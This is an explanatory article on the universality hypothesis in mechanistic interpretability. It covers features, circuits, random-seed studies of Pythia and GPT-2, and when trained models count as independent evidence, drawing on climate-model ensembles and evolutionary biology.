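# Which trained models count as independent samples in tests of universality

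## What does the universality hypothesis claim, and about which networks?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody designs the resulting computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out this computation from the network's internal parts. Researchers often study one network at a time, so it matters whether findings about one network apply to others. The universality hypothesis is that they do, because different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same internal features and circuits.

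### What fixes a trained network

A training run starts with an architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and which operations they perform. The network learns from data, such as images or text, and the order of the data matters because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. Language models also have a tokenizer, which cuts text into the short units (tokens) that the network takes in. The objective is the quantity that training reduces, such as the error in predicting the next token, and the optimizer is the rule for changing the weights to reduce it. Many models are then trained further, for instance on human ratings of their answers.

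A training run's recipe is everything that determines the run except chance. Chance enters mostly at the start, when the weights are set to random numbers. A single number, the seed, determines those starting weights and, in some setups, the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds produce networks with different weights that are usually about equally good at the task.

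### Features and circuits

For each input, every neuron in a layer produces a number, its activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a scalar function of the input. In practice they look for directions in a layer's activations, meaning weighted sums of neurons, and often a single neuron is enough. Their first example is curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

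A circuit is a set of features plus the weights that connect them. Each curve detector takes its input largely from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Its weights from simpler detectors of similar orientation are positive along the arc of a curve, and its weights from those of the opposite orientation are negative, so it adds up evidence for short tangents along one arc. Olah and colleagues set weights by hand following this description and got neurons that behaved much like the trained ones. In language models, the parts of a circuit are often attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's.

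*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature more strictly than the 2020 glossary does. A feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept and must also be causally relevant, meaning that raising or suppressing it changes the behaviour tied to that concept. A direction that only correlates with curves meets the 2020 definition but not this one, so two networks can share a feature under the older definition without sharing it under the newer one.

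### How the claim took shape

Before the universality hypothesis had its name, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether networks that perform equally well have also learned the same things internally. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. They then correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another, over the validation images, and paired the units up. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3, which is a poor match, especially for the best of 96 candidates. Agreement was weakest in the fourth layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features and that each also has some of its own. They also found that groups of units in different networks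 span the same low-dimensional subspaces, although the individual units in those groups do not match.

Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They showed curve detectors in four vision architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and they had seen a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on the scene dataset Places365 instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also explained that correlation cannot show that two features are the same, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures. To demonstrate universality properly, they said, researchers would need to characterise several features closely, find them in many models, and show that the same weights connect them. Success would open the way to a "periodic table" of features for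 any network. If universality were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine elements of finite groups, a task on which the whole computation can be checked. A finite group is a finite set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as adding hours on a clock face or doing one reshuffling of five cards after another. The paper concludes that all the networks used the same algorithm. The network turns the two inputs *a* and *b* into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the matrix for *abc*⁻¹, which is largest when *c* equals *ab*. Every group has several basic families of matrices that work for this, and the choice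 of families varied with the random seed. Over 50 seeds on the card-shuffling group, the networks most often used two families, but sometimes more, and not always the same ones.

Chughtai and colleagues therefore split the hypothesis into two forms. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share only common principles, which each implements with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The researchers took their results as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

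### The same in what respect?

Their networks share an algorithm but differ in their features, so whether they count as universal depends on what has to match. The strictest standard requires the features to match one by one. For large models, researchers usually get the list of features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable concept. But SAEs are themselves trained from random seeds, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on hypotheses of this kind, cites work in which SAEs with different seeds shared only some of their directions. A mismatch between two models' SAE features can therefore come from the SAEs. As a control, researchers can train a second SAE on the same model and measure how much the two SAEs' features differ.

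A looser standard requires only that the networks' activations have the same geometry. If one rotation of network A's activation space maps all its feature directions onto those of network B, the individual neurons can look unrelated even though the distances and angles between inputs are identical. Li and colleagues had already asked whether one network's space might be a rotated copy of another's. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which compares seeds of a two-layer transformer and of the small language model Pythia-70m, proposes defining universality this way, so that features count as the same if some rotation makes them match. If this is right, tools that work on activations should transfer between seeds once the rotation has been applied, and tools that work on individual weights should transfer less well. The standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because a rotation in 512 dimensions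 has 130,816 free parameters. A good fit is therefore weak evidence unless the same rotation also aligns features that weren't used to find it.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) builds this tolerance in. It compares how two networks arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rotating either network's activations leaves the score unchanged. In its linear form, with X and Y holding the two networks' activations (one row per input, column averages subtracted), it is

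CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A low score need not mean different features. Networks may store more features than they have dimensions, a condition known as superposition, and *From Plato to Aristotle* points to a result that two networks holding the same features in this way can still have a low CKA.

Whether networks learn the same algorithm is a separate question, and opinions on it can reverse without any new networks. Zhong and colleagues found differences among networks trained on modular addition that looked like a counterexample to universality. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined those networks and argue that they share a geometry, under certain conditions on how they encode their inputs.

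A linear probe tests for less than any of this. It is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations at one layer. If it succeeds, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Two models that pass the same probe may therefore have very little else in common.

The word "strong" has two meanings here. Chughtai and colleagues, and Barez and colleagues, use "strong universality" for a claim about how closely networks agree. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses the term for claims about how many networks agree, namely that different systems converge on the same representation whatever their architecture or input data. The best-known of these is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A result can support one kind of claim without affecting the other.

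### Which networks?

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes the difficulty as a sampling problem. A psychologist who tests some people to learn about people in general goes wrong if nearly all of them are English speakers from rich Western countries. Similarly, interpretability researchers study particular model instances but want to draw conclusions about language models, or networks, in general. Trott defines a model instance as the combination of an architecture, a set of starting weights and a dataset. Nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be, so researchers have trouble naming the population their instances stand for or justifying their choice of instances.

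The triple is enough to raise the question, but it is a simplification. It doesn't separately include the tokenizer, the optimizer or later training, and Trott allows for further axes. He tried the framework on one type of attention head across several seeds and sizes of a single model suite, and describes these models as arguably the simplest possible population.

One objection is that automated tools may soon analyze every new model, which would make extrapolation unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need an account of what makes two models alike, if only to interpret the results. Another objection is that developers seldom release versions of a model trained from different random seeds. Trott agrees and thinks the problem is worse, because even the full set of existing models is shaped by research and commercial interests and is not a representative sample of possible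 models.

At least four populations could be meant, from narrow to wide:

- reruns of one recipe, where only the seed changes;
- today's language models, the ones that developers have actually trained;
- all networks that do the task well, whatever their architecture or data;
- all networks that could be trained, including those that nobody has had a reason to build.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of networks matters. It studies indirect-object identification, in which a model reads a sentence that mentions two people and must complete it with the name of the one who receives something. To find out which attention heads carry the answer, the researchers ran a model on two prompts, copied the activations of a chosen set of heads from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They defined the size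 of the circuit as the smallest number of heads for which this swap succeeds more often than a set threshold, and tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The circuit had two heads in each of five models that share one training recipe and differ only in seed, but three in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model with the same architecture. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the task.

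The finding that "two heads carry the answer" held in all five reruns of the one recipe. Five is a small sample. If only 55% of all reruns needed two heads, five out of five would still do so about one time in twenty. The finding also depends on the threshold. When He and colleagues raised it to 0.95, some of the seed models needed three heads, and in one language model the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A claim about reruns therefore has to specify a threshold and a stopping point along with the recipe.

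The same data are much weaker evidence about today's language models. The five seed models share one training recipe, GPT-2 small used another, and the results differ between the two. With only one run of GPT-2 small, we can't tell whether the recipe or chance caused the difference. All six are also small models with a 2019 design. He and colleagues examined seven newer instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) of up to 7.6 billion parameters. On a different task, recalling facts, two of these models had perfect accuracy, one with a circuit of two heads and the other with a circuit of three. Unlike the possible reruns of a recipe, today's models form a finite list, and someone with access to all of them could examine each one.

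The finding is false if it is meant to cover all networks that do the task well, because GPT-2 small does the task well and needs three heads. It also can't be stated in terms of attention heads, since a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, may have none. The claim would have to concern components in general, and their number varies too. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the circuit took two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one. Harder tasks might still leave less room for variation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) contains a related theorem: if two networks' representations become more alike while both train towards a common goal, the individual axes that the task uses also become aligned. Because the theorem assumes that the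 networks are already converging, it cannot show that networks that perform well do converge.

For all networks that could be trained, even the claim that "most networks need two heads" has no definite meaning until somebody decides how much weight to give each possible architecture and dataset. Sampling cannot settle those weights, so the claim has to be argued from what causes networks to be similar. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives three explanations for similar representations, and each covers different networks. In networks with random features, similarity follows from the law of large numbers and should hold wherever there are enough features. In deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps, it comes from a bias in the standard training algorithm, and a different optimizer might remove it. In more realistic settings, the evidence suggests that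 it comes from structure in the data. If so, it extends to networks trained on data with that structure, and there is no reason to expect it in other networks.

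## What does it mean for two trained models to be independent?

When researchers find the same feature in two language models, the universality hypothesis explains the match by the fact that both networks learned to predict text and the feature helps with that. A shared tokenizer that makes the feature almost unavoidable could explain the match equally well, as could one model being a further-trained copy of the other. Two models are independent evidence for a claim when they have nothing in common, apart from the cause the claim is about, that could by itself make them agree.

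### What a second model adds

The definition rests on a result in probability theory. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) measures how strongly a finding supports a hypothesis by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio for two findings together is the product of their separate ratios if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one finding tells us nothing more about the other.

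An example with invented numbers shows how much this condition matters. Suppose a feature occurs in 90% of networks if a certain universality claim is true, and in 30% if it is false. Finding the feature in one network has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises confidence in the claim from 50% to 75%. Finding it in a second, independent network multiplies the odds by 3 again and raises confidence to 90%. Now suppose the two networks share a tokenizer that can produce the feature by itself. If the claim is false but the first network has the feature, the tokenizer is a likely cause, so the probability that the second network has it too is higher, say 80% rather than 30%. The second finding then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, and confidence rises from 75% to 77%.

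Even the two independent networks in this example are correlated. Before looking at either, the undecided person expects to find the feature in the second network with a probability of 60%. Finding it in the first raises that probability to 75%, because the claim now looks more likely to be true. Since the truth of the claim causes this agreement, counting it as dependence would discard the evidence that the comparison was meant to collect.

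Stegenga and Menon use the term "pseudorobustness" for agreement that looks like independent support but comes from a shared source. Their example is the mesosome, a structure that biologists of the 1950s and 1960s believed they had discovered inside bacteria. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and after preparing the bacteria in several ways, but most scientists later decided that the preparation had created it. Stegenga and Menon think some shared assumptions are harmless. Two instruments that both depend on wave optics can still give independent evidence, because nobody seriously doubts wave optics. A shared assumption is a problem when it could be wrong and could have produced the agreement.

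### Independent for which claim?

So two models can be independent for one claim and dependent for another. Suppose they share a tokenizer and little else. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If the text contained A followed by B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. This works for any tokens, so the shared tokenizer is unlikely to be why both models have induction heads. But the tokenizer can affect how a model represents numbers. One tokenizer may split 1,234 into single digits while another keeps three digits together, so the network has to build its representation of the quantity from different pieces. If both models represent numbers in the same way, the shared tokenizer could well be the reason.

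What counts as a rival explanation for similarity between models also depends on the population the claim covers. If the claim is about all networks that do the task well, any part of the training recipe is a possible rival explanation, and two reruns share the whole recipe. The recipe is not a rival if the claim is only about its reruns, because it is then part of the claim.

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that probabilistic independence is the wrong idea. His main case is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, then saw the same motion in pollen from other plants and in powdered minerals. Later physicists changed the container, the liquid and the lighting, and the motion persisted. Any two of these experiments had nearly everything in common, so if one was misleading because of, say, how the particles were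 suspended, the other probably was too. Yet scientists rightly treated the series as strong evidence for moving molecules, because each change removed one rival explanation.

This is a good objection to treating independence as a property that a pair of models simply has or lacks. It is less of a problem if independence is defined relative to a claim and its rivals. Two models that differ only in their tokenizers provide poor independent evidence that all networks learn a feature, but they are the right pair to compare if the tokenizer is the only rival explanation left. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the things varied are scientific models instead of experiments. Trained networks are closer to Brown's powders in this respect, since universality researchers study the networks themselves and do not use them to represent something else.

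### Kinds of shared cause

Biologists have to distinguish the same two explanations for similarity. Bats and whales have a similar arrangement of forelimb bones because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Bats and insects evolved wings separately, and only separate evolution is evidence that flight favours wings. Independence can differ between traits for the same two species. Bats and birds inherited their forelimb bones from a common ancestor but evolved wings separately, so they are independent evidence about wings but not about forelimb bones.

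Copying weights is the closest thing networks have to biological inheritance. Developers often start a new model from the weights of an old one, then train it further, remove parts of it or combine it with another model. The new model begins with every feature of the old one, apart from those in any removed parts. Copying is the strongest shared cause because it is enough on its own to explain why the two models agree.

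A model can also learn from another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. The new model starts from random weights, so it copies none of the other model's internals directly. But it learns to reproduce the other model's behaviour, including behaviour that ordinary text would not have taught it, and may develop similar features as a result. Distillation is therefore a form of lineage, as is copying weights.

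Two models may also share training data and a tokenizer. Shared data cause more difficulty than shared lineage because the universality hypothesis itself predicts that similar tasks lead to similar features. The data correspond to the environment in biology. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens, and biologists explain this by the behaviour of light, which is the same for both. Similarly, two networks may both represent grammatical number because English has singular and plural nouns. But a dataset also has accidents, such as a legal notice that appears ten thousand times. Agreement between models supports the hypothesis when it comes from the structure of English, but not when it comes from an accident like this.

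Networks may also share a design, meaning the architecture, objective and optimizer. Nearly all current language models are transformers trained to predict the next token, so comparing them cannot show whether a feature they share comes from language itself or from how transformers process it.

Selection is easier to overlook than shared weights, data or design. Developers release models that perform well and discard most of the others. Suppose that half of all possible training runs produce a certain feature, that the feature improves benchmark scores, and that developers release only the high scorers. Ten released models from ten developers could then all have the feature, even with no weights, data or design in common. Adding an eleventh released model would not correct the bias, because it would have been selected in the same way. This selection is harmless if the claim is only about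 networks that do the task well, but it can make a feature that half of training runs produce look universal among networks trained on the task.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) uses a much narrower definition, under which two models are independent if they started from independent random weights. It treats everything else about training as fixed, so two models can count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other's outputs. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to test whether someone built a model from someone else's weights. Of the shared causes above, the definition rules out only inherited weights, so models that pass the test may still share all the others.

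### What climate scientists mean by independence

Climate scientists have argued about this longer than machine learning researchers have. About 30 climate models, which are large simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, contributed to recent rounds of an international comparison project called CMIP. The models agree on many things, and scientists debate how much confidence this agreement should give. *On the meaning of independence in climate science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) points out that 30 runs of one model would also agree, whether the model was good or bad. Modelling centres share code and methods, so the 30 models may count as fewer than 30 independent samples but more than one.

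Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, require independent models to reach their solutions "in unique ways," though the solutions themselves may be the same. They compared the errors of 24 models against observations of 35 climate quantities, after removing the part of each model's errors that matched the average error of the whole collection. Nine pairs of models still had clearly similar errors, and in all nine the models came from the same centre or shared code. Two runs of a single model correlated at about 93%, more than any two different models did. When Pennell and Reichler dropped six models that were closely related to others in the collection, the effective number of models, meaning how many unrelated ones would carry the same information, rose by less than 10%. Most of the similarity therefore did not come from relationships that could be identified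 from a list of centres.

Their requirement is about methods, but they measure results. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, a review of the debate, note that different models can arrive at very similar outputs through different mechanisms. The requirement has to be adapted for neural networks, because universality is a claim about internal mechanisms. If two networks had to compute the answer differently to count as independent, no independent pair could confirm universality. Instead, each network must have acquired its mechanism by a separate route.

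Climate models' errors resemble one another, so the average of many models keeps a bias that does not shrink as the collection grows. Many climate scientists once assumed, often without stating it, that each model's output equals the truth plus an independent random error. Annan and Hargreaves show that, under this assumption, 19 models would put climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually results from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, at 3.2 °C, give or take 0.3, with 95% confidence. Researchers could then make the estimate as precise as they liked by building more models.

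Annan and Hargreaves propose to define independence relative to a reference. Models A and B are independent given a reference S if

P(A | B, S) = P(A | S),

which means that someone who already knows S would not change their prediction of A on learning B. They let S be a set of unlabelled model outputs and ask a researcher to guess which output belongs to a particular model. With 24 candidates and no other information, the researcher can only give each a probability of about 0.04. Then the researcher sees the output of a second model, with its name, from the same centre. Guessing that relatives have similar outputs gave the right candidate a typical probability of 0.09, averaged over nine such pairs and three climate variables. Models from the same centre are therefore dependent, given this reference.

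Under this definition, independence depends on what the researcher knows. Annan and Hargreaves accept that ignorance implies independence, because someone who has no idea that two models share code has no reason to change their guess. This would be a bad rule for testing universality, because developers disclose little about how they train their models. Two models with the same undisclosed training data would count as independent until somebody found out, even though the shared cause was there all along. When the training history is secret, it's better to call the dependence of two models unknown.

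Another approach is to compare models' outputs and give less weight to models that are too similar. Annan and Hargreaves object that this penalises models for being accurate. If two models both lie within a distance *d* of reality, they cannot be more than 2*d* apart, so good models must be similar. Abramowitz and colleagues illustrate the same point with two models that lie close together. The models look like near-duplicates until the observations turn out to lie between them, and then they look like two good estimates with errors in opposite directions. In their view, models should agree wherever observations determine the answer, and independence matters only elsewhere.

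Climate scientists can subtract the observed climate from each model's output and compare the errors. Universality researchers can't do the same, because nobody has an observed list of the features a network ought to have. A high CKA score between two networks could come from shared lineage or from convergence, and the score alone doesn't show which. A rule that discounted similar networks would therefore discount any evidence for universality. Researchers are trying to explain the similarity, so they have to judge the dependence between networks from how the networks were made.

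Abramowitz and colleagues compare these two ways of judging independence to classifying living things by ancestry or by observed likeness. They see practical problems with using ancestry. One study they describe counted the components that climate models share, and found that even a single identical component measurably affected the results. But it had to rely on version numbers, which different centres assign differently. Even with complete histories, it is not obvious how much to discount a model for sharing a component. As a general-purpose rule, they recommend using one model per institution, but leaving out near-copies submitted by different institutions and keeping several models from one institution if their approaches really differ. They also conclude that dependence changes with the question being studied, because different parts of a model affect different results.

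### Hard cases

A useful check for any pair of models is whether they would probably still agree if one ingredient they share were replaced.

Two checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different moments of one training run, are not independent samples. The later checkpoint is the earlier one after more training, so finding a feature in both shows little more than that the feature lasted. Checkpoints can still test claims about the run itself, such as the claim that a circuit stays the same once it has formed. He and colleagues saw circuit size change late in one model's training, which is evidence against that claim.

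Two SAEs trained on one model also count as a single sample, since there is still only one network. If both find the same feature, the SAE's random initialization is probably not the reason, but this doesn't show whether another network has the feature. Two SAEs of the same design might both split the activations in a way that comes from the design, much as several methods of preparing bacteria for microscopy produced the mesosome, an artifact once thought to be a cell structure. Similarly, two networks with no common history can look alike because researchers examined both with the same kind of SAE.

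Two models trained from the same recipe with different seeds are independent samples of what that recipe produces, unless the researchers also kept the data order the same, which gives the models a shared cause. If the two models agree, they count for little more than one sample in support of a claim about all language models. But a claim that all networks learn the same features should hold most easily between networks that differ only in their seed, so a disagreement there is strong evidence against it. This is why Li and colleagues' finding that each of four image classifiers had some features of its own was so informative, even though all four came from a single recipe.

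A fine-tuned copy of a model (the same weights after further training) may behave very differently from the original and have a new name and developer. Zhu and colleagues found a way to detect the connection from the weights. The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their weights leaves the computation unchanged. Separate training runs produce unrelated orders, but a fine-tuned copy keeps the original's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. Among 21 models with the architecture of Llama 2, a language model released by Meta, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of these models had been trained from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

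A second version of the test, which also works across architectures, traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the larger Llama 3.1-8B and found layers that Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B share. Models with different names, sizes or even architectures may therefore share an origin. In a test of what networks learn from ordinary text, a parent and its copy are close to one sample, because the copy started its own training with the parent's features. To test whether fine-tuning preserves those features, researchers need to use the parent as the baseline and compare many such pairs with different parents.

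The last case is two laboratories that train on the same web crawl, a copy of a large part of the public internet. Their models have separate weights and probably different tokenizers and filtering rules. How much the shared crawl reduces their independence depends on the feature. Any large collection of English would teach a network about plural nouns, so replacing the crawl would probably change nothing, and the two models are close to independent for a claim about plurals. They are less independent for a claim about a feature that responds to cookie notices, because both were trained on the same pages containing those notices. Newer crawls also contain text that earlier language models wrote, so two laboratories that never exchanged anything may both have trained on the outputs of the same third model, and may not know how much of their data came from it.

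## What does agreement among random seeds show?

Universality should hold most easily between two training runs that differ only in their random seed. Researchers have compared such runs by their neurons, attention heads, SAE features and predictions, mostly in language models small enough to train many times.

### What a seed changes

Li and colleagues changed only the starting weights of their image classifiers. In language models, a new seed often changes more than that. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) took the five smallest models of Pythia, a suite of language models built for research, and trained each one nine more times. Including the originals, this gave ten runs at each size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All runs used the same code, settings and documents, which came from the Pile, an English text collection of about 300 billion tokens. The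 seed set both the starting weights and the order of the documents before they were packed into training sequences, so the sequences also differed between runs.

The Pythia seeds vary both the initial weights and the data order, so a difference between two runs could come from either. Agreement between them is slightly better evidence than agreement between runs with identical data order, because it held despite one more source of variation. All the Pythia seed studies described below use these runs, so data order varied in all of them. Rivière and Trott (2025) write in *Start Making Sense(s)* that the seeds read an identical sequence of tokens, but van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, report that the sequences differed.

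Everything else stayed the same, including the batch size and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the weight updates are at each point in training.

### Few individual neurons recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared models trained with the same recipe. They chose the most favourable conditions for finding universality so that their result would put a rough upper limit on what to expect from models that differ more. They used five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which another group had trained from different starting weights. They list data order and seed as separate variables, but don't make clear whether data order also changed between these runs.

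In "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models", the researchers ran 100 million tokens through models trained from different random seeds. They correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in each of the others, keeping the best match in each. With tens of thousands of candidates, some neurons will match fairly well by luck, so the researchers repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons with a random matrix, which acts roughly like a rotation and leaves no individual neuron intact. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation with the real neurons exceeded the average with the mixed ones by more than 0.5. Only 1.23% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium, 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M passed.

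The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text. A neuron with a good match in one of the other four models generally had one in all of them. For the universal neurons, the correlations of the best and worst of the four matches differed by 0.105 on average, so comparing against four models gave much the same result as comparing against one would have.

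Gurnee and colleagues say that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, so the percentages depend partly on that choice. The low percentages are good evidence against the claim that networks learn the same individual neurons. They are weaker evidence against shared features, since two networks can represent the same feature without sharing any individual neuron.

### Attention heads agree on when but less on where

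The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers have to match heads across training runs by what they do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) matches them by their attention scores, which measure how strongly each token attends to each other token. Two runs' scores for the same text can be compared directly, even if the networks' internal directions are unrelated.

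Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes. At 16 checkpoints, he calculated the average share of attention that each head gave from a token to the one just before it, using ten English stories. In all four sizes, a strong previous-token head tended to emerge at about step 1,000 of 143,000. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, attention to the previous token started rising slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak.

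This agreement on timing is real but coarse. Pythia's early checkpoints come at steps 128, 256, 512 and so on, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 950 would look simultaneous. The shared learning-rate schedule also contributes to the agreement. It increases the size of the updates until about step 2,000, so any head that needs a certain amount of learning would appear at a similar step in every run. Evidence from outside the suite suggests that the schedule is not the whole explanation. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had seen induction heads form after about 2.5 billion tokens, and Pythia reaches a similar count, 2 billion, at step 1,000.

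The heads' locations were less consistent across seeds. In the six-layer, 14-million-parameter model, the previous-token heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Rivière and Trott found the same split when they looked for heads that help with ambiguous words. They gave the model phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" and measured the attention from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. In all nine seeds, this attention grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the most attention was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

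Both findings come from the same nine networks, and they may also concern the same heads. In the test phrases, the informative word always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so a head that attends to the previous token would score well. One of the two main heads in the original run turned out to do this. When Rivière and Trott inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mostly to "of". The second study is therefore a useful check on the measurement, but it adds no new networks to the sample.

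When Rivière and Trott disabled the two layer-3 heads in the original run, the model's representations fit human judgments of word meaning less well. Disabling two other heads in that layer reduced the fit much less. They tracked attention and performance in the nine new seeds but did not disable any heads. We therefore know that the position of the most attentive head varies between seeds, but not whether each seed depends on that head to the same degree.

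The split between layers contradicts universality only if universality requires a given function to be in the same layer of every network. It's compatible with the claim that every network develops a head with that function, which is the claim most researchers care about.

### A structure that the tokenizer helps to produce

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained a small transformer (3 million parameters, 16 attention heads) from four seeds, varying both the starting weights and the order of the training batches. For each token in its context, they estimated how strongly each head was involved in predicting or suppressing it, which gave 16 numbers per token. They then used a standard algorithm to map the tokens in two dimensions, placing tokens with similar numbers close together.

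The four maps looked very similar. Word beginnings, word endings and numbers each occupied a similar region in every seed. In the map the researchers examined most closely, spaces and line breaks formed a separate protrusion, which they traced to a previously unknown structure for counting these tokens.

Wang and colleagues partly attribute the importance of spaces to the tokenizer. They cut GPT-2's vocabulary from 50,000 tokens to 5,000, which often leaves a space as a separate token instead of joining it to the next word. All four seeds used this tokenizer. Their agreement shows that the structure does not depend on one particular set of starting weights, but training a fifth seed with the same tokenizer would not show whether a model with another tokenizer would develop it.

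### Do the seeds make the same predictions?

Runs of one recipe usually reach similar accuracy but get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about five in eight.

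Agreement peaked early in training, at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to do better than guessing. The researchers suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong default answers.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this over the whole course of training. They took five seeds of each of the five Pythia sizes and compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

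KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) ),

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two seeds assign to token s, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two seeds make identical predictions. They averaged it over pairs of seeds and 4,662 positions in the text, and found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probability to every token, so they resemble one another without having learned anything.
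- From step 16 to 256, they become much more alike as they learn how common each token is, regardless of context.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they move sharply apart as they begin to use the context.
- After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again, at about the time that induction heads form.

The models' error fell throughout, so during the third phase the seeds were getting closer to the true distribution of text while getting further from one another. This is possible because each seed was learning different parts of the distribution first.

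In the last phase, larger models became alike faster, and the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. Models trained from different seeds converged well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but on rare tokens they finished further apart than they began. One of the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used, seed 3, is a known outlier at the largest size, 410 million parameters, where van der Wal and colleagues had found sudden jumps in its error during training. Including it should make the largest models look less alike, so it is unlikely to explain why larger models became alike faster.

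This method only works for models with fairly similar training recipes. As Fehlauer and colleagues note, it compares probabilities token by token, so it doesn't work for two models with different tokenizers unless someone first converts their predictions to a common unit.

The largest seed experiment here involves models with 1.7 billion parameters. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a 2026 conference abstract by Smith, Reddy and Schwab, describes variants that differ in the seed for the starting weights, the data order, or the subset of data they were trained on. The variants' predictions differed but became more similar over training, which fits the pattern for the larger Pythia models. The abstract gives no numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown. Comparing data subsets also goes beyond a seed test, because it changes part of the training recipe.

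### Features that match only after a rotation

SAE features should be a better unit of comparison than single neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, compares them across nine seeds of Pythia-70m. McCann trained an SAE on one seed's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, and then applied it to the other seeds' activations. At the inner layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. He then used one batch of text to fit a rotation between each pair of seeds. After rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other seeds' activations. McCann concludes that independently trained transformers learn the same features in randomly rotated coordinates.

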